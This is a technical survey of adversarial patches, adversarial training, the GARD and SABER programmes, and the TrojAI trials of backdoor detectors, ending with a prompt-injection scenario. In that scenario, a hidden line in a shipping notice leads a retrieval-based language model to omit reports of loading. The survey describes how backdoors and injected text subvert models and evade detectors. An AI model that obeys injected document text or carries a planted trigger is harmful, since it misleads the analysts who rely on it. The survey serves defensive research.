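Adversarial training, the usual way to harden an image model without a certificate, amounts to solving one problem inside another:

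$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\max_{\tilde x\in B(x,\varepsilon)}L\left(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image from the training set $D$, $y$ is its true label, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable weights of the model $f$. The loss $L$ rises as the model's answer gets worse, and $B(x,\varepsilon)$ contains every altered version of $x$ within distance $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum represents the attacker finding the most harmful permitted alteration, and the outer minimum represents the defender choosing weights that keep the average loss low despite it.

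Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it, usually with a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) used it in *ARMOR* to train classifiers for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images from radar echoes and so works at night and in bad weather. For each pixel, PGD calculates whether a brighter or darker value would raise the loss, then changes the pixel by two units in that direction on the usual scale of 0 to 255. It limits each pixel's total change from its original value to eight units. After ten such steps, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the altered images, then moves on to the next batch.

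Each of the ten steps takes about as much work as an ordinary training update, so training needs roughly eleven times the computation. Robust models often have to be wider or deeper as well, which makes them slower to run. This is a problem on small satellites, which have little computing power. Compression helps. Wickramasinghe and colleagues shrank one network to about an eighteenth of its size, and its accuracy under attack fell only from 75% to 73%.

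Their test of military vehicles used ten vehicle types from MSTAR, a public US Air Force collection of radar images. Three adversarially trained networks labelled 92–98% of the unaltered images correctly, and 75–84% under a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial training seems to reduce accuracy on unaltered images only modestly. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues report in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022 by the US research organisation RAND, that ordinary networks had already exceeded 99% on MSTAR. That suggests a loss of between one and seven percentage points, although the comparison is rough because the networks differ.

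Ships were much harder to identify. Wickramasinghe and colleagues used five types of ship and only 500 training images from FUSAR-Ship, a set of radar images. The same three designs reached 45–55% accuracy on unaltered images and 39–42% under attack. The attack lowered accuracy by only 6 to 12 points, but this doesn't show that the classifiers were robust, because they were wrong about half the time even without an attack. An agency trying to identify ships in a foreign port would need to improve its training data before its defences.

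Even the 84% figure may be too high, because the test attack was only a longer version of the one used in training. That attack also required changing pixels in the finished image, which the navy in the port example cannot do. The navy could use a painted or printed patch, which can change pixels by far more than the eight units covered in training.

Radar images may be somewhat easier to defend. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) argues that they contain so little information that effective attacks tend to need strong, visible changes. But it also describes "negative robustness", in which a model withstands tampering with the target because it relies on the background instead. For example, a classifier that had learned to recognise a naval berth might withstand any change to the ship but still report a warship after the ship had left.

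*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) adapts randomized smoothing to radar by using synthesised views of the target, and reports substantial gains on MSTAR against general and radar-specific attacks. But these results again cover only classification, because the MSTAR images researchers normally use are cropped to show one centred vehicle.

### The Mojave field test

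*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-documented outdoor test, which found that printed patches did not work. The researchers, from RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, used a property in the Mojave Desert in Kern County, California, with cabins, a garage, Joshua trees and scrub. A drone followed a single Jeep Wrangler around the site and recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). Bright sun caused glare, the Jeep raised dust, and trees sometimes hid part of the vehicle.

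All four detectors used Faster R-CNN, a well-known design from 2015, and were first trained on COCO, a large collection of general photographs. One received no further training. The other three were trained further, one on satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels (xView), one on aerial images of cars with 15-centimetre pixels (COWC), and one on drone pictures of a Humvee in the Californian desert. The team used full knowledge of each detector to design a small and a large patch for it.

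The researchers measured the damage in mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more objects, places boxes more accurately and makes fewer false detections. When they pasted the patches into image files, the larger patch cut the Humvee detector's score from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.71. The aerial car detector's score fell from 0.45 to 0.00 with the designed patch and to 0.27 with the random one.

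The team then printed patches on paper and fabric, fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route. The main patches were four feet (1.2 metres) square. If they had worked as they did digitally, the detectors would have reported many false objects inside the patch and missed real ones nearby. The team found no frame in which this happened.

The printed patches still produced false detections when the researchers photographed them close up with a phone, and so did digital copies pasted into the desert footage. These checks made a simple mistake less likely and left the change of size as the main suspected cause of the failure. One of the small patches covered 160 pixels of a satellite image, equivalent to a square 48 metres wide on the ground, but the printed version was 40 times smaller in each direction. In a further digital test, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of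 its size removed the effect completely.

Hartnett and colleagues concluded that such patches posed no immediate threat to overhead detection, but they attached several caveats:

- They tried few conditions and only one type of attack, and judged some of the results by eye.
- They had not tuned any detector to the site, and each took only one to eight hours to train. The satellite-image detector scored 0.05 on its own test images, compared with 0.28 for the winner of the xView contest. The detector without extra training scored close to zero on overhead images.
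- They trained only one patch on randomly resized images, although the attack's designers had included random transformations to make patches work outdoors. It did no better than the others.

They considered the imperfect detectors partly realistic, because many users would also have to adapt a general model with limited data. This is a fair point about a small military unit with a drone, but it is less convincing for an agency with archives of satellite imagery and the money to train its own models.

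RAND's publications also differ on how complete the failure was. Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the paper's, report that in a test with the same Jeep, patches disturbed the detectors from about 100 feet, causing the software to draw two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. The effect disappeared above that height. Both accounts can be true if the paper counts only the intended effect, since drawing two boxes on the Jeep does not hide it. But an analyst who relied on automated counts would still get the wrong number of vehicles.

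### Why another printed patch worked

A more recent experiment had much more success at low altitude. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports tests with printed patches on and around three cars, using cameras about 40 metres above a side street and 60 metres above a car park. The target was YOLOv3, another established detector, with extra training on overhead images of cars. The paper's table of physical results cites an earlier work, so the measurements may be older than the paper.

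On the side street, a patch roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Strips laid around the car reduced it less, to 43–75%, even though they had caused the largest fall in confidence in digital tests. In the car park, confidence fell to 21% of normal in shade, but only to 51% and 75% in two tests in sunlight. The 20–34% range for roof patches in the paper's abstract excludes the car park results.

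These figures measure the detector's confidence, and a less confident detector may still find the car. For example, if a detector normally gives the car a score of 0.95 and reports anything above 0.5, it would still report the car if the score fell to 75% of normal (0.71), but not if it fell to 25% (0.24). Woo and Lee do not report how many cars the detector missed outdoors.

Several differences could explain why this attack succeeded where RAND's failed. With the same camera and lens, a car seen from 120 metres covers about a quarter as many pixels as it does from 60 metres, and about a ninth as many as from 40 metres. Woo and Lee also trained their patches under random changes of size, angle and brightness, and designed them to lower the detector's score for whether any object was present. RAND's patches mainly worked by creating false objects, which is poorly suited to hiding a car. Nobody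 has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Both teams saw some effect from low altitude and neither showed one from 120 metres or higher, so the results conflict less than they appear to.

Weather may not protect the detector from adversarial patches. With simulated rain, fog and other changes in the digital images, the detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 0.34 without a patch and at most 0.14 with an optimised one. Patches trained on simulated weather reduced mAP more than those trained without it in all six comparisons. Woo and Lee conclude that this training does not help the attacker, because the resulting patches reduced the detector's confidence less, but mAP is closer to what an analyst cares about.

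Target size matters even more in satellite images. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, the roof patch would cover only about four pixels by three, too few to show a detailed pattern. A ship's deck 150 metres long and 20 metres wide would cover about 500 pixels by 67. The failure of patches on a Jeep is therefore good evidence that small vehicles are hard to hide from satellites with patches, but weak evidence about warships, which neither team tested. Both teams also used old detector designs and did not test a defence.

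### From GARD and Armory to SABER

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to make tests of defences more systematic through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and simple measures of robustness often had little to do with security. GARD sought defences that would work against broad categories of attack. Its researchers released Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests in set scenarios, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that Hartnett and colleagues used for their patches. The programme also produced APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical patches work in real scenes.

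Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives reference results for overhead images made with CARLA, a driving simulator. The baseline defence is JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail and may remove some of the attacker's pattern with it. Armory ran two patch attacks, on colour images alone and on colour images with a depth channel, which records the distance to each point. The table shows mean average precision (mAP) on 20 development images.

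| Input | Attack | No defence: clean | No defence: attacked | JPEG: clean | JPEG: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Adversarial Patch | 0.65 | 0.05 | no result | no result |
| Colour | Robust DPatch | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Colour and depth | Robust DPatch | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

On colour images, JPEG compression lowered the score both with and without an attack. Under Robust DPatch, it nearly halved false objects, from 16.9 to 9.0 per image, but the detector missed 52% of real objects, up from 40%. This makes compression a poor choice against an opponent who wants to hide ships. Adding a depth channel helped much more than compression did, but ordinary satellite photographs do not have one. The test used so few images that score differences of two or three hundredths mean very little.

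Armory reports no result with the defence in place for Adversarial Patch, the stronger attack, on colour images. To design a patch, the attacker's software has to calculate how each pixel affects the output, and Armory's version of JPEG compression blocks this calculation. A determined opponent could try approximating the compression step, so the missing result should not count in the defence's favour. The figures also do not show what GARD's best defences could do, because they come from a baseline, which is only a simple method for others to improve on.

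RAND's Mojave test used Robust DPatch, which the table shows was much weaker than the other attack in Armory's settings. The result therefore does not show whether a stronger attack would have worked from 400 feet.

GARD was due to end in fiscal 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that some of the programme's tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which could adapt them for military use. A DARPA official called the defences state of the art, but the article gives no test results.

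DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), focuses on finding weaknesses in military systems. It is setting up a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf. DARPA says researchers have mostly tested attacks in well-controlled settings, that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational ones, and that the risks to battlefield AI remain "largely unknown". It treats the lack of operational tests as a gap to fill. This is more cautious than RAND's position in 2022, when RAND took the failure of its patches as a sign of low risk.

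SABER's design addresses some weaknesses of earlier tests. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team will receive different amounts of information about the target, to show how much access matters. The red team will also have to consider several sensors together, including colour cameras and laser ranging on ground vehicles, and colour and thermal cameras on a drone. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes four months of planning followed by nine months with four exercises and repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles.

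The work is still at an early stage. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. No SABER results appear to be public yet. Future results will be more relevant to vehicles and drones in combat than to satellite images viewed by analysts.

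### Cheaper deceptions and faster repairs

RAND argues more broadly that an opponent who wants to hide something usually has easier options than an adversarial patch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work from realistic distances. That could suit a fixed site, but not a moving vehicle. The opponent would also have to guess the angle and scale of the image, while a camouflage net requires no knowledge of the detector. The study did not cover decoys, another old and cheap method.

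The evidence for this argument is suggestive but incomplete. RAND did not compare patches with camouflage in the desert, but it did compare sophisticated and crude attacks on software that identifies speakers in recordings. A sophisticated adversarial attack lowered that software's accuracy from 82% to 70%, whereas added static lowered it to 56% and a reduced sampling rate to 32%. In Woo and Lee's digital test, a random pattern on the car's roof cut the detector's mAP from 0.56 to 0.20, and the optimised patch cut it to 0.06. The random pattern thus achieved nearly three quarters of the patch's effect with no knowledge of the model. But a random pattern had no effect on RAND's Humvee detector, so crude methods are not reliable either.

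In a small experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, Zhang and colleagues measured how much secrecy protects a model. An attacker with a full copy of the model reduced its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who had neither the training data nor its design still reduced it to 18%. RAND recommends protecting this information anyway, because doing so forces the opponent to spend more.

Several of RAND's proposed defences rely on a deception that fools one detector or sensor failing against another. An agency could run detectors at different image sizes, since a patch that works at one size may fail at another. It could also compare optical images with radar and intercepted signals, because a printed pattern that fools a camera would not fool a radar. Zhang and colleagues warn against a simple majority vote between sensors, citing the fatal Uber self-driving crash of 2018, in which several sensors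 failed to identify a pedestrian correctly. They did not test these combinations against an attacker who had prepared for them, and Woo and Lee's patches show that attackers can train for changes of size.

Video gives the defender many more chances to detect an object than a satellite that takes one picture a day. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a patch with a 99% success rate would still fail once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, and those failures might be enough to track a vehicle. This assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated, but neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next.

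RAND emphasises repairing models over building a perfect one, and compares the problem to electronic warfare in the Second World War. Radar and radio devices kept failing as each side found countermeasures, and the advantage went to the side that noticed sooner and fielded a replacement faster. Repair worked well in a simulation with corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that appear as bright spots on radar. Reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detector's mAP from 0.57 to 0.32, and retraining on images with reflectors raised it to 0.56. But the retrained model was tested only on the same kind of reflector, and RAND expected that larger ones could hide a scene completely.

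Replacing a model also requires a good one to switch to. Zhang and colleagues considered splitting the training data to build spare models, but models trained on a third of the data reached only 10–12% accuracy under attack, compared with 18% for a model trained on all of it. Retraining on the newly discovered attack is more promising. RAND estimates that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, installing new software takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks.

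Those times start only when somebody notices the attack, and RAND says noticing it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. A missed object produces no alarm, and in RAND's scenario people review only the positive detections. An agency that wanted to repair its ship detector quickly would have to send analysts a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing. Even then, if the fleet needed to stay hidden for only a week, it might sail before the agency had repaired the detector.

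## Blind trials of backdoor detectors in the TrojAI programme

Replacing a compromised ship detector helps only if the replacement is clean. An agency that buys or downloads a model usually cannot see its training data, so it would have to look for a backdoor in the trained model itself. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up the Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) programme to develop tools for detecting such backdoors.

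IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. IARPA presented the programme to possible contractors in February 2019 and invited proposals that May. Work began in 2020, and an extension in 2022 added more kinds of model and attempts to repair them. Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International led the teams that built detectors. NIST and three other research institutions tested them.

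The fullest account is the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 23 January 2026). Organisers, testers and contractors all wrote parts of it, so in some chapters developers describe their own tools.

The trials covered only one way of attacking the analytic pipeline, which is to plant a backdoor in a model. A good detector could check the port's ship-detection software for backdoors before anyone used it, but the trials did not test whether a language model would treat a planted shipping notice as true or follow an instruction hidden in one. They also did not test what an analyst would do with a warning.

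### How the trials worked

For each round, the testers built a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and divided it into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training set with the answers and kept the other two on a NIST server. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, which the server ran without a network connection. Over the whole programme, the collections contained 19,264 models, from tiny networks to language models with up to nine billion parameters.

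The testers decided against sending the models to the teams, because people could then have examined them by hand. A blind trial measures what the tool finds without its makers' help, and nobody can adjust the alarm threshold after seeing the answers. When a benchmark's answers are public, developers can help the tool and adjust the threshold to fit them.

The scores still leaked some information. Teams could submit about every 12 hours and keep whatever changes helped, and the leaderboard's main table showed each team's best attempt. The holdout set was a check on this. In the examples that Reese and colleagues discuss from the image round of February 2021, detectors did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had probably not tuned their tools to the test set. NIST's *Results* warns that a leaderboard score applies only to that dataset and does not measure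 a detector's general quality.

The first triggers were coloured polygons on pictures of traffic signs. Some worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. Other triggers were colour filters over the whole picture. In the object detection rounds, a trigger could make the box around an object disappear. One model missed a zebra with a patch on it but found all the other zebras, and a ship detector could miss just the one marked ship. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* reports that the programme also used overhead images of an aircraft parked beside a red "X". Kristopher Reese, the programme manager, estimated that the triggers in some test models worked 90–95% of the time.

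Each detector gave every model a probability $p$ of having a backdoor. TrojAI at first scored these with cross-entropy:

$$-\left[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and lower scores are better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69, while an output of 0.99 for a clean model scores 4.6. Teams spent a lot of time making their probabilities less extreme, which improved their scores without finding any more backdoors. The programme later made ROC-AUC its main measure because it depends only on how well a detector ranks the models.

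Backdoors are probably much rarer among the models an agency buys than in a TrojAI round, so a larger share of the agency's alarms would be false. If a detector caught 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, 90% of its alarms would be correct in TrojAI, but only about 8% would be correct if one model in 100 had a backdoor.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis searches a model's weights for traces of a backdoor without running the model. The detector's developer starts with many models known to be clean or backdoored. Software summarises each layer's weights with statistics such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A conventional classifier learns which combinations of these statistics indicate a backdoor and estimates the probability that each new model has one.

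A method from the University of California, San Diego shows why a backdoor might leave a trace. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each label. If a trigger has to turn any picture at all into "merchant ship", that row must respond to a much wider range of features than the others, so large positive weights build up in it. The researchers added up each row,

$$s_c=\sum_j W_{cj}$$

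and used a standard outlier test to see whether one sum stood out. The method is designed for triggers that work on every class, so it may miss one that affects only landing ships.

An attacker can also reorder a network's neurons without changing its outputs, which moves the weights that a classifier has learned to check. Sorting each layer's weights by size solves this. On handwriting models from a separate competition, sorting raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But it discards the information in each weight's position, and on one group of TrojAI image models it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80. Sorting seems to help when models were trained from different random starting points and to hurt when they all started from the same public model.

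Large models are harder to check because the backdoor can be spread over many small changes. ICSI found that detection accuracy fell as models grew, even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. Its researchers caution that larger models also produce more statistics for the classifier to learn from, so it needs more example models.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For images, a common version solves this problem:

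$$\min_{m,t}\;\sum_i L\left(f\big((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot t\big),\,c\right)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The $x_i$ are clean pictures, $t$ is a candidate pattern, and the mask $m$ determines which pixels the pattern covers ($\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel). The loss $L$ is low when the model $f$ gives the suspected false label $c$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours a small mask. For each possible label $c$, the software starts with an arbitrary pattern, calculates which changes would push the model towards $c$, makes them and repeats. If a tiny patch makes the model label almost every warship a "merchant ship", and no patch that small works for any other label, the model is suspect.

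In object detection, the search has to cover many combinations of classes and boxes. Existing tools took an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, took a few hundred seconds. It tries a pattern on all boxes for a few steps, then concentrates on those where the false label's confidence score is rising.

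Software cannot change a word in small steps, as it can a pixel's brightness, so the same team's PICCOLO represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those instead. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to the most likely words.

An attacker who knows about these searches can design a backdoor to evade them. Some TrojAI researchers showed this with GRASP, which changes how sharply a model's output varies around the trigger. GRASP evaded gradient-based searches without making the backdoor less effective. The testers made later rounds harder, and for one round on Android malware they first tried existing detectors on their backdoors. But they did not build backdoors to defeat each submitted detector, so a good TrojAI score is not evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks.

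### Results for images and text

The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues give for each method in eight rounds. A dash means their chapter on the method has no score. The chapter on weight analysis does not always make clear whether a score came from the hidden models, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
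| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment in text, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The two object detection rounds are the most relevant to the port. The first used two model designs and one dataset, and weight analysis and trigger inversion both scored 0.96. The second used more varied designs and data. The same weight-analysis method fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on its settings, which is close to guessing. The best alternative weight-analysis method reached 0.75, while trigger inversion still scored 0.93. An agency that buys object detection models from several suppliers probably faces conditions closer to those of the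 second round.

The inversion scores may overstate how well the method works, because they cover only the 17 rounds in which the report considers it successful. Weight analysis needs no sample images and is usually fast once the classifier has been built, so an agency could use it to screen many models and then run trigger inversion on the suspicious ones. Trigger inversion can produce a pattern that an engineer can test, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

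### Detectors outside their own round

NIST tested whether detectors generalised by running those submitted to three image classification rounds in 2020 and 2021 on models from the other rounds. Many did poorly. One team's detector did well in the December 2020 round but badly on models from the rounds before and after it. SRI's entries did well in the February 2021 round but failed to generalise to either earlier round. A team that included Purdue did better, and its last detectors also worked well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on those from December.

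The same team's submissions show how overfitting arises. Three of its early submissions for February 2021 did very well on the published training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The next did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and was the first to reach the programme's target. A vendor comparing these versions only on its own examples would have chosen one that did worse on hidden models.

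Techniques were even harder to transfer between kinds of AI. Those that worked on images often failed on language, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. In a later analysis, the testers found that many detectors still worked despite changes in model design and source data, but were extremely sensitive to the inspected model's learning rate and length of training, either of which a supplier can easily change without meaning to hide anything.

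An agency is also unlikely to have hundreds of labelled examples of the kind of model it wants to buy. The organisers therefore published fewer training models in later rounds, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored. One of the more successful methods for this situation trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model. The students may not learn the backdoor, so the method looks for statistical differences between them and the original. Reese and colleagues report that most teams adapted to having less data, but they list the problem as under-explored.

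Combining detectors from different teams gave better results on the test models than combining several from one team. The improvement did not always carry over to the holdout models, so an agency would need fresh models to check whether a combination was worth the extra effort.

### Natural trojans

Some clean models behave as if they had a backdoor. A classifier trained on images that always show cows on grass may label almost anything on grass as a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". These weaknesses caused many false alarms, because trigger inversion can find a pattern that reliably changes the model's answer even though nobody planted it.

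Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. It swaps parts of the network's internal activity between pictures of two classes until the labels swap too, which identifies the features that distinguish the classes. It then finds the features that the suspected trigger changes. If the two sets of features largely match, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. For example, a patch that resembles a merchant ship's cargo hatches would probably count as natural for a model that confuses warships with merchant ships. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41% and of another by 25%.

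Whether such an alarm is false depends on whether the agency is checking for sabotage or for vulnerability. It would be wrong to accuse the supplier of sabotage over a natural trojan, but an opposing navy that discovered the pattern could paint it on a deck, and the model would fail just as it would with a planted trigger. A model that passes Ex-Ray's test may therefore be unsafe to use even if nobody has tampered with it.

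### Repairing a backdoored model

A large model is expensive to discard, so TrojAI added repair rounds in its final year. *Sample rejection* leaves the model unchanged and refuses inputs that seem to contain a trigger. Peraton's tools make small changes to clean pictures, record how the model's output varies, and reject a picture whose output varies differently. *Input purification* tries to remove the trigger before the model sees it. Boston University's team blurred the pictures because triggers tend to have sharp detail, but blurring also affects the sharp detail of real objects, such as a ship only a few dozen pixels long.

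*Model correction* changes the weights. One method, SEAM, retrains the model on random labels to erase both its proper task and the backdoor, then trains it on the task again with a small set of clean examples. Other methods prune suspect neurons or train a new model to imitate the old one.

The programme scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

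If a repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 9% and accuracy on ordinary inputs from 80% to 76%, fidelity is $0.90\times0.95$, or about 0.86. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so fidelity depends only on the loss of accuracy.

In the image round of June 2024, simple pruning left an attack success rate of 24% and reduced accuracy on clean models to 51%, for a fidelity of 0.52. An agency that pruned every model as a precaution would have ruined many clean ones. SRI's software compared the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, then corrected suspicious activity. With this method, attack success was 7% and accuracy on clean models was 98%. Fidelity was 0.97 in the results table and 0.94 in the text.

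SRI had trained this software on 288 labelled networks from an earlier round with similar tasks and triggers. An agency might not have such networks. In a separate experiment, using reference pictures from a different domain raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29%.

Language models proved much harder to repair. The best entry in an October 2024 snapshot of the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52 and left the triggers working 66% of the time. A program that changed nothing would have had a fidelity of about 0.43, because the table's averages imply that about nine of the 21 test models were clean. Another team cut attack success to 41%, but its models' score on a general knowledge test fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

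Engineers can calculate fidelity only in a trial, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. An engineer who reconstructs and removes one trigger still does not know whether the model contains another, and some TrojAI models had as many as four. Reese told SIGNAL Media before the programme ended that training a smaller model to imitate the suspect one was "pretty reliable" for removing some triggers. The final report, however, treats complete removal as an unsolved problem.

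### Large language models

Reese and colleagues conclude that today's large language models make "traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible". The perfect scores in the April 2024 round are largely consistent with this conclusion, given how the backdoors in that round worked.

The testers had trained the models to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, which left an obvious trace. For example, given only the word "mercury", one model would complete its trigger phrase with "laboratory thermometer". BAIT, Purdue's detector, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. Once the first word of a planted sentence is in place, the rest tends to follow even without the trigger. For a set of harmless prompts, BAIT therefore starts the answer with each item in the model's vocabulary in turn and measures how confidently the model continues with the same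 words across all the prompts.

The round had only 12 test models. If half had backdoors, a random ranking would separate them perfectly from the clean models once in 924 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, but 12 models cannot represent many kinds of backdoor. In its developers' own tests on 125 language models, BAIT had a reported average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older search methods. This is good evidence that BAIT can find backdoors that produce fixed sentences. It would probably find one that made a model write "No naval activity has been observed" word for word, but not one that made the model play down loading in different words each time.

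The testers moved in that direction with their next set of language models, which answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product, often in wording that had not appeared in training. The report's table of trigger-inversion results has no entry for this round. Other researchers have used a whole subject, such as computer science, as a trigger, so a detector may have no particular phrase to reconstruct.

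Examining a model's internal activity may offer another way to detect such backdoors. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the activity in one layer of a model to distinguish inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. Reese and colleagues report that probes can detect backdoor behaviour in language models effectively, often best in the early to middle layers, although the results depended significantly on how the testers had trained the planted response into the model. But these probes have to learn from labelled examples, so someone must already know the trigger. Their success shows that a simple classifier can detect a known trigger from the model's activity, but it does not show that a defender could find an unknown one.

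Sparse autoencoders do not need those labels. They represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, each ideally corresponding to something a person can recognise. The final report says that the method has potential, but that isolating the features of a particular backdoor can be difficult without more supervised training. The agency therefore still has no demonstrated way to search for an unknown trigger using sparse autoencoders.

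Recent work that Reese and colleagues review gives their pessimism some support. *BackdoorLLM* (2025), a benchmark covering several families of language models, found backdoor attacks broadly effective and suggested that larger models may be more vulnerable to some of them. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (2025) is more encouraging because it avoids searching for the trigger. It asks the model to write out its reasoning for each answer and checks whether the reasoning supports the conclusion, on the theory that a backdoor takes a shortcut from trigger to output. This needs no access to the weights, so an agency could try it on a commercial model. But it would have to run on every answer, and it might miss a backdoor that also produced plausible reasoning.

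The word "obsolete" therefore overstates TrojAI's results. The programme's detectors found simple backdoors in language models of modest size, but it did not test them on the largest commercial models, and it describes its work on language models as introductory. An agency could reasonably use such a tool to reject a crudely altered model, but a clean result on a large language model would be very weak evidence that a careful opponent had not tampered with it.

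## Experiments on language models that read hostile documents

A hostile document can change a language model's output when the model reads it, and so mislead an analyst even if the model has no backdoor. Researchers have proposed many defences, but most of their tests check whether the model takes an unwanted action, such as forwarding a file. An intelligence agency also has to worry about summaries that leave out what an opponent wants hidden, and these omissions are harder to measure.

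### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Before the model answers, software joins the developer's standing instructions ($s$), the analyst's question ($q$) and the ten retrieved documents ($d_1$ to $d_{10}$) into one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then writes its answer $y$ one token at a time, and every earlier token can affect the probability of the next:

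$$P(y_t\mid s,\,q,\,d_1,\ldots,d_{10},\,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

Markers show where each part of a language model's input begins, and developers train the model to follow the text in some parts and treat the rest only as material to read. But the model processes every part with the same weights, so whether it treats a sentence in a document as an instruction depends on what it learned in training. Training can make it rare for the model to follow instructions in a document, but can't rule it out.

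A program can protect a database from SQL injection by sending a user's text in a separate field that the database never executes. In a report covered by Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, calls the lack of such a separation the primary weakness of language models. The report concludes that targeted training helps but does not protect the models sufficiently.

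### From retrieval to summary

Suppose the opposing navy publishes a shipping notice containing the hidden line about leaving out reports of loading. The search component compares the analyst's question with the documents in its collection, and the notice ranks fourth because it names the port and the right week. Software then extracts the text from the page and removes the formatting that hid the line, so the model receives the line as plain text like everything else.

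The line is harmless if the model treats it as part of the notice, but if the model follows it as an instruction, the draft describes routine traffic and leaves out two genuine local reports of loading. Every sentence in the draft may still be true and correctly cited, so the analyst would notice the gap only by opening the two uncited reports.

The damage can also continue after the question has been answered. If the agency saves the draft in the collection, a later search may retrieve it as the agency's own work, with no link to the notice. The Center for Internet Security warns that injected text can persist in this way. It describes a demonstration in which a malicious email entered an assistant's retrieval database, and the assistant then wrote further emails containing the same instructions.

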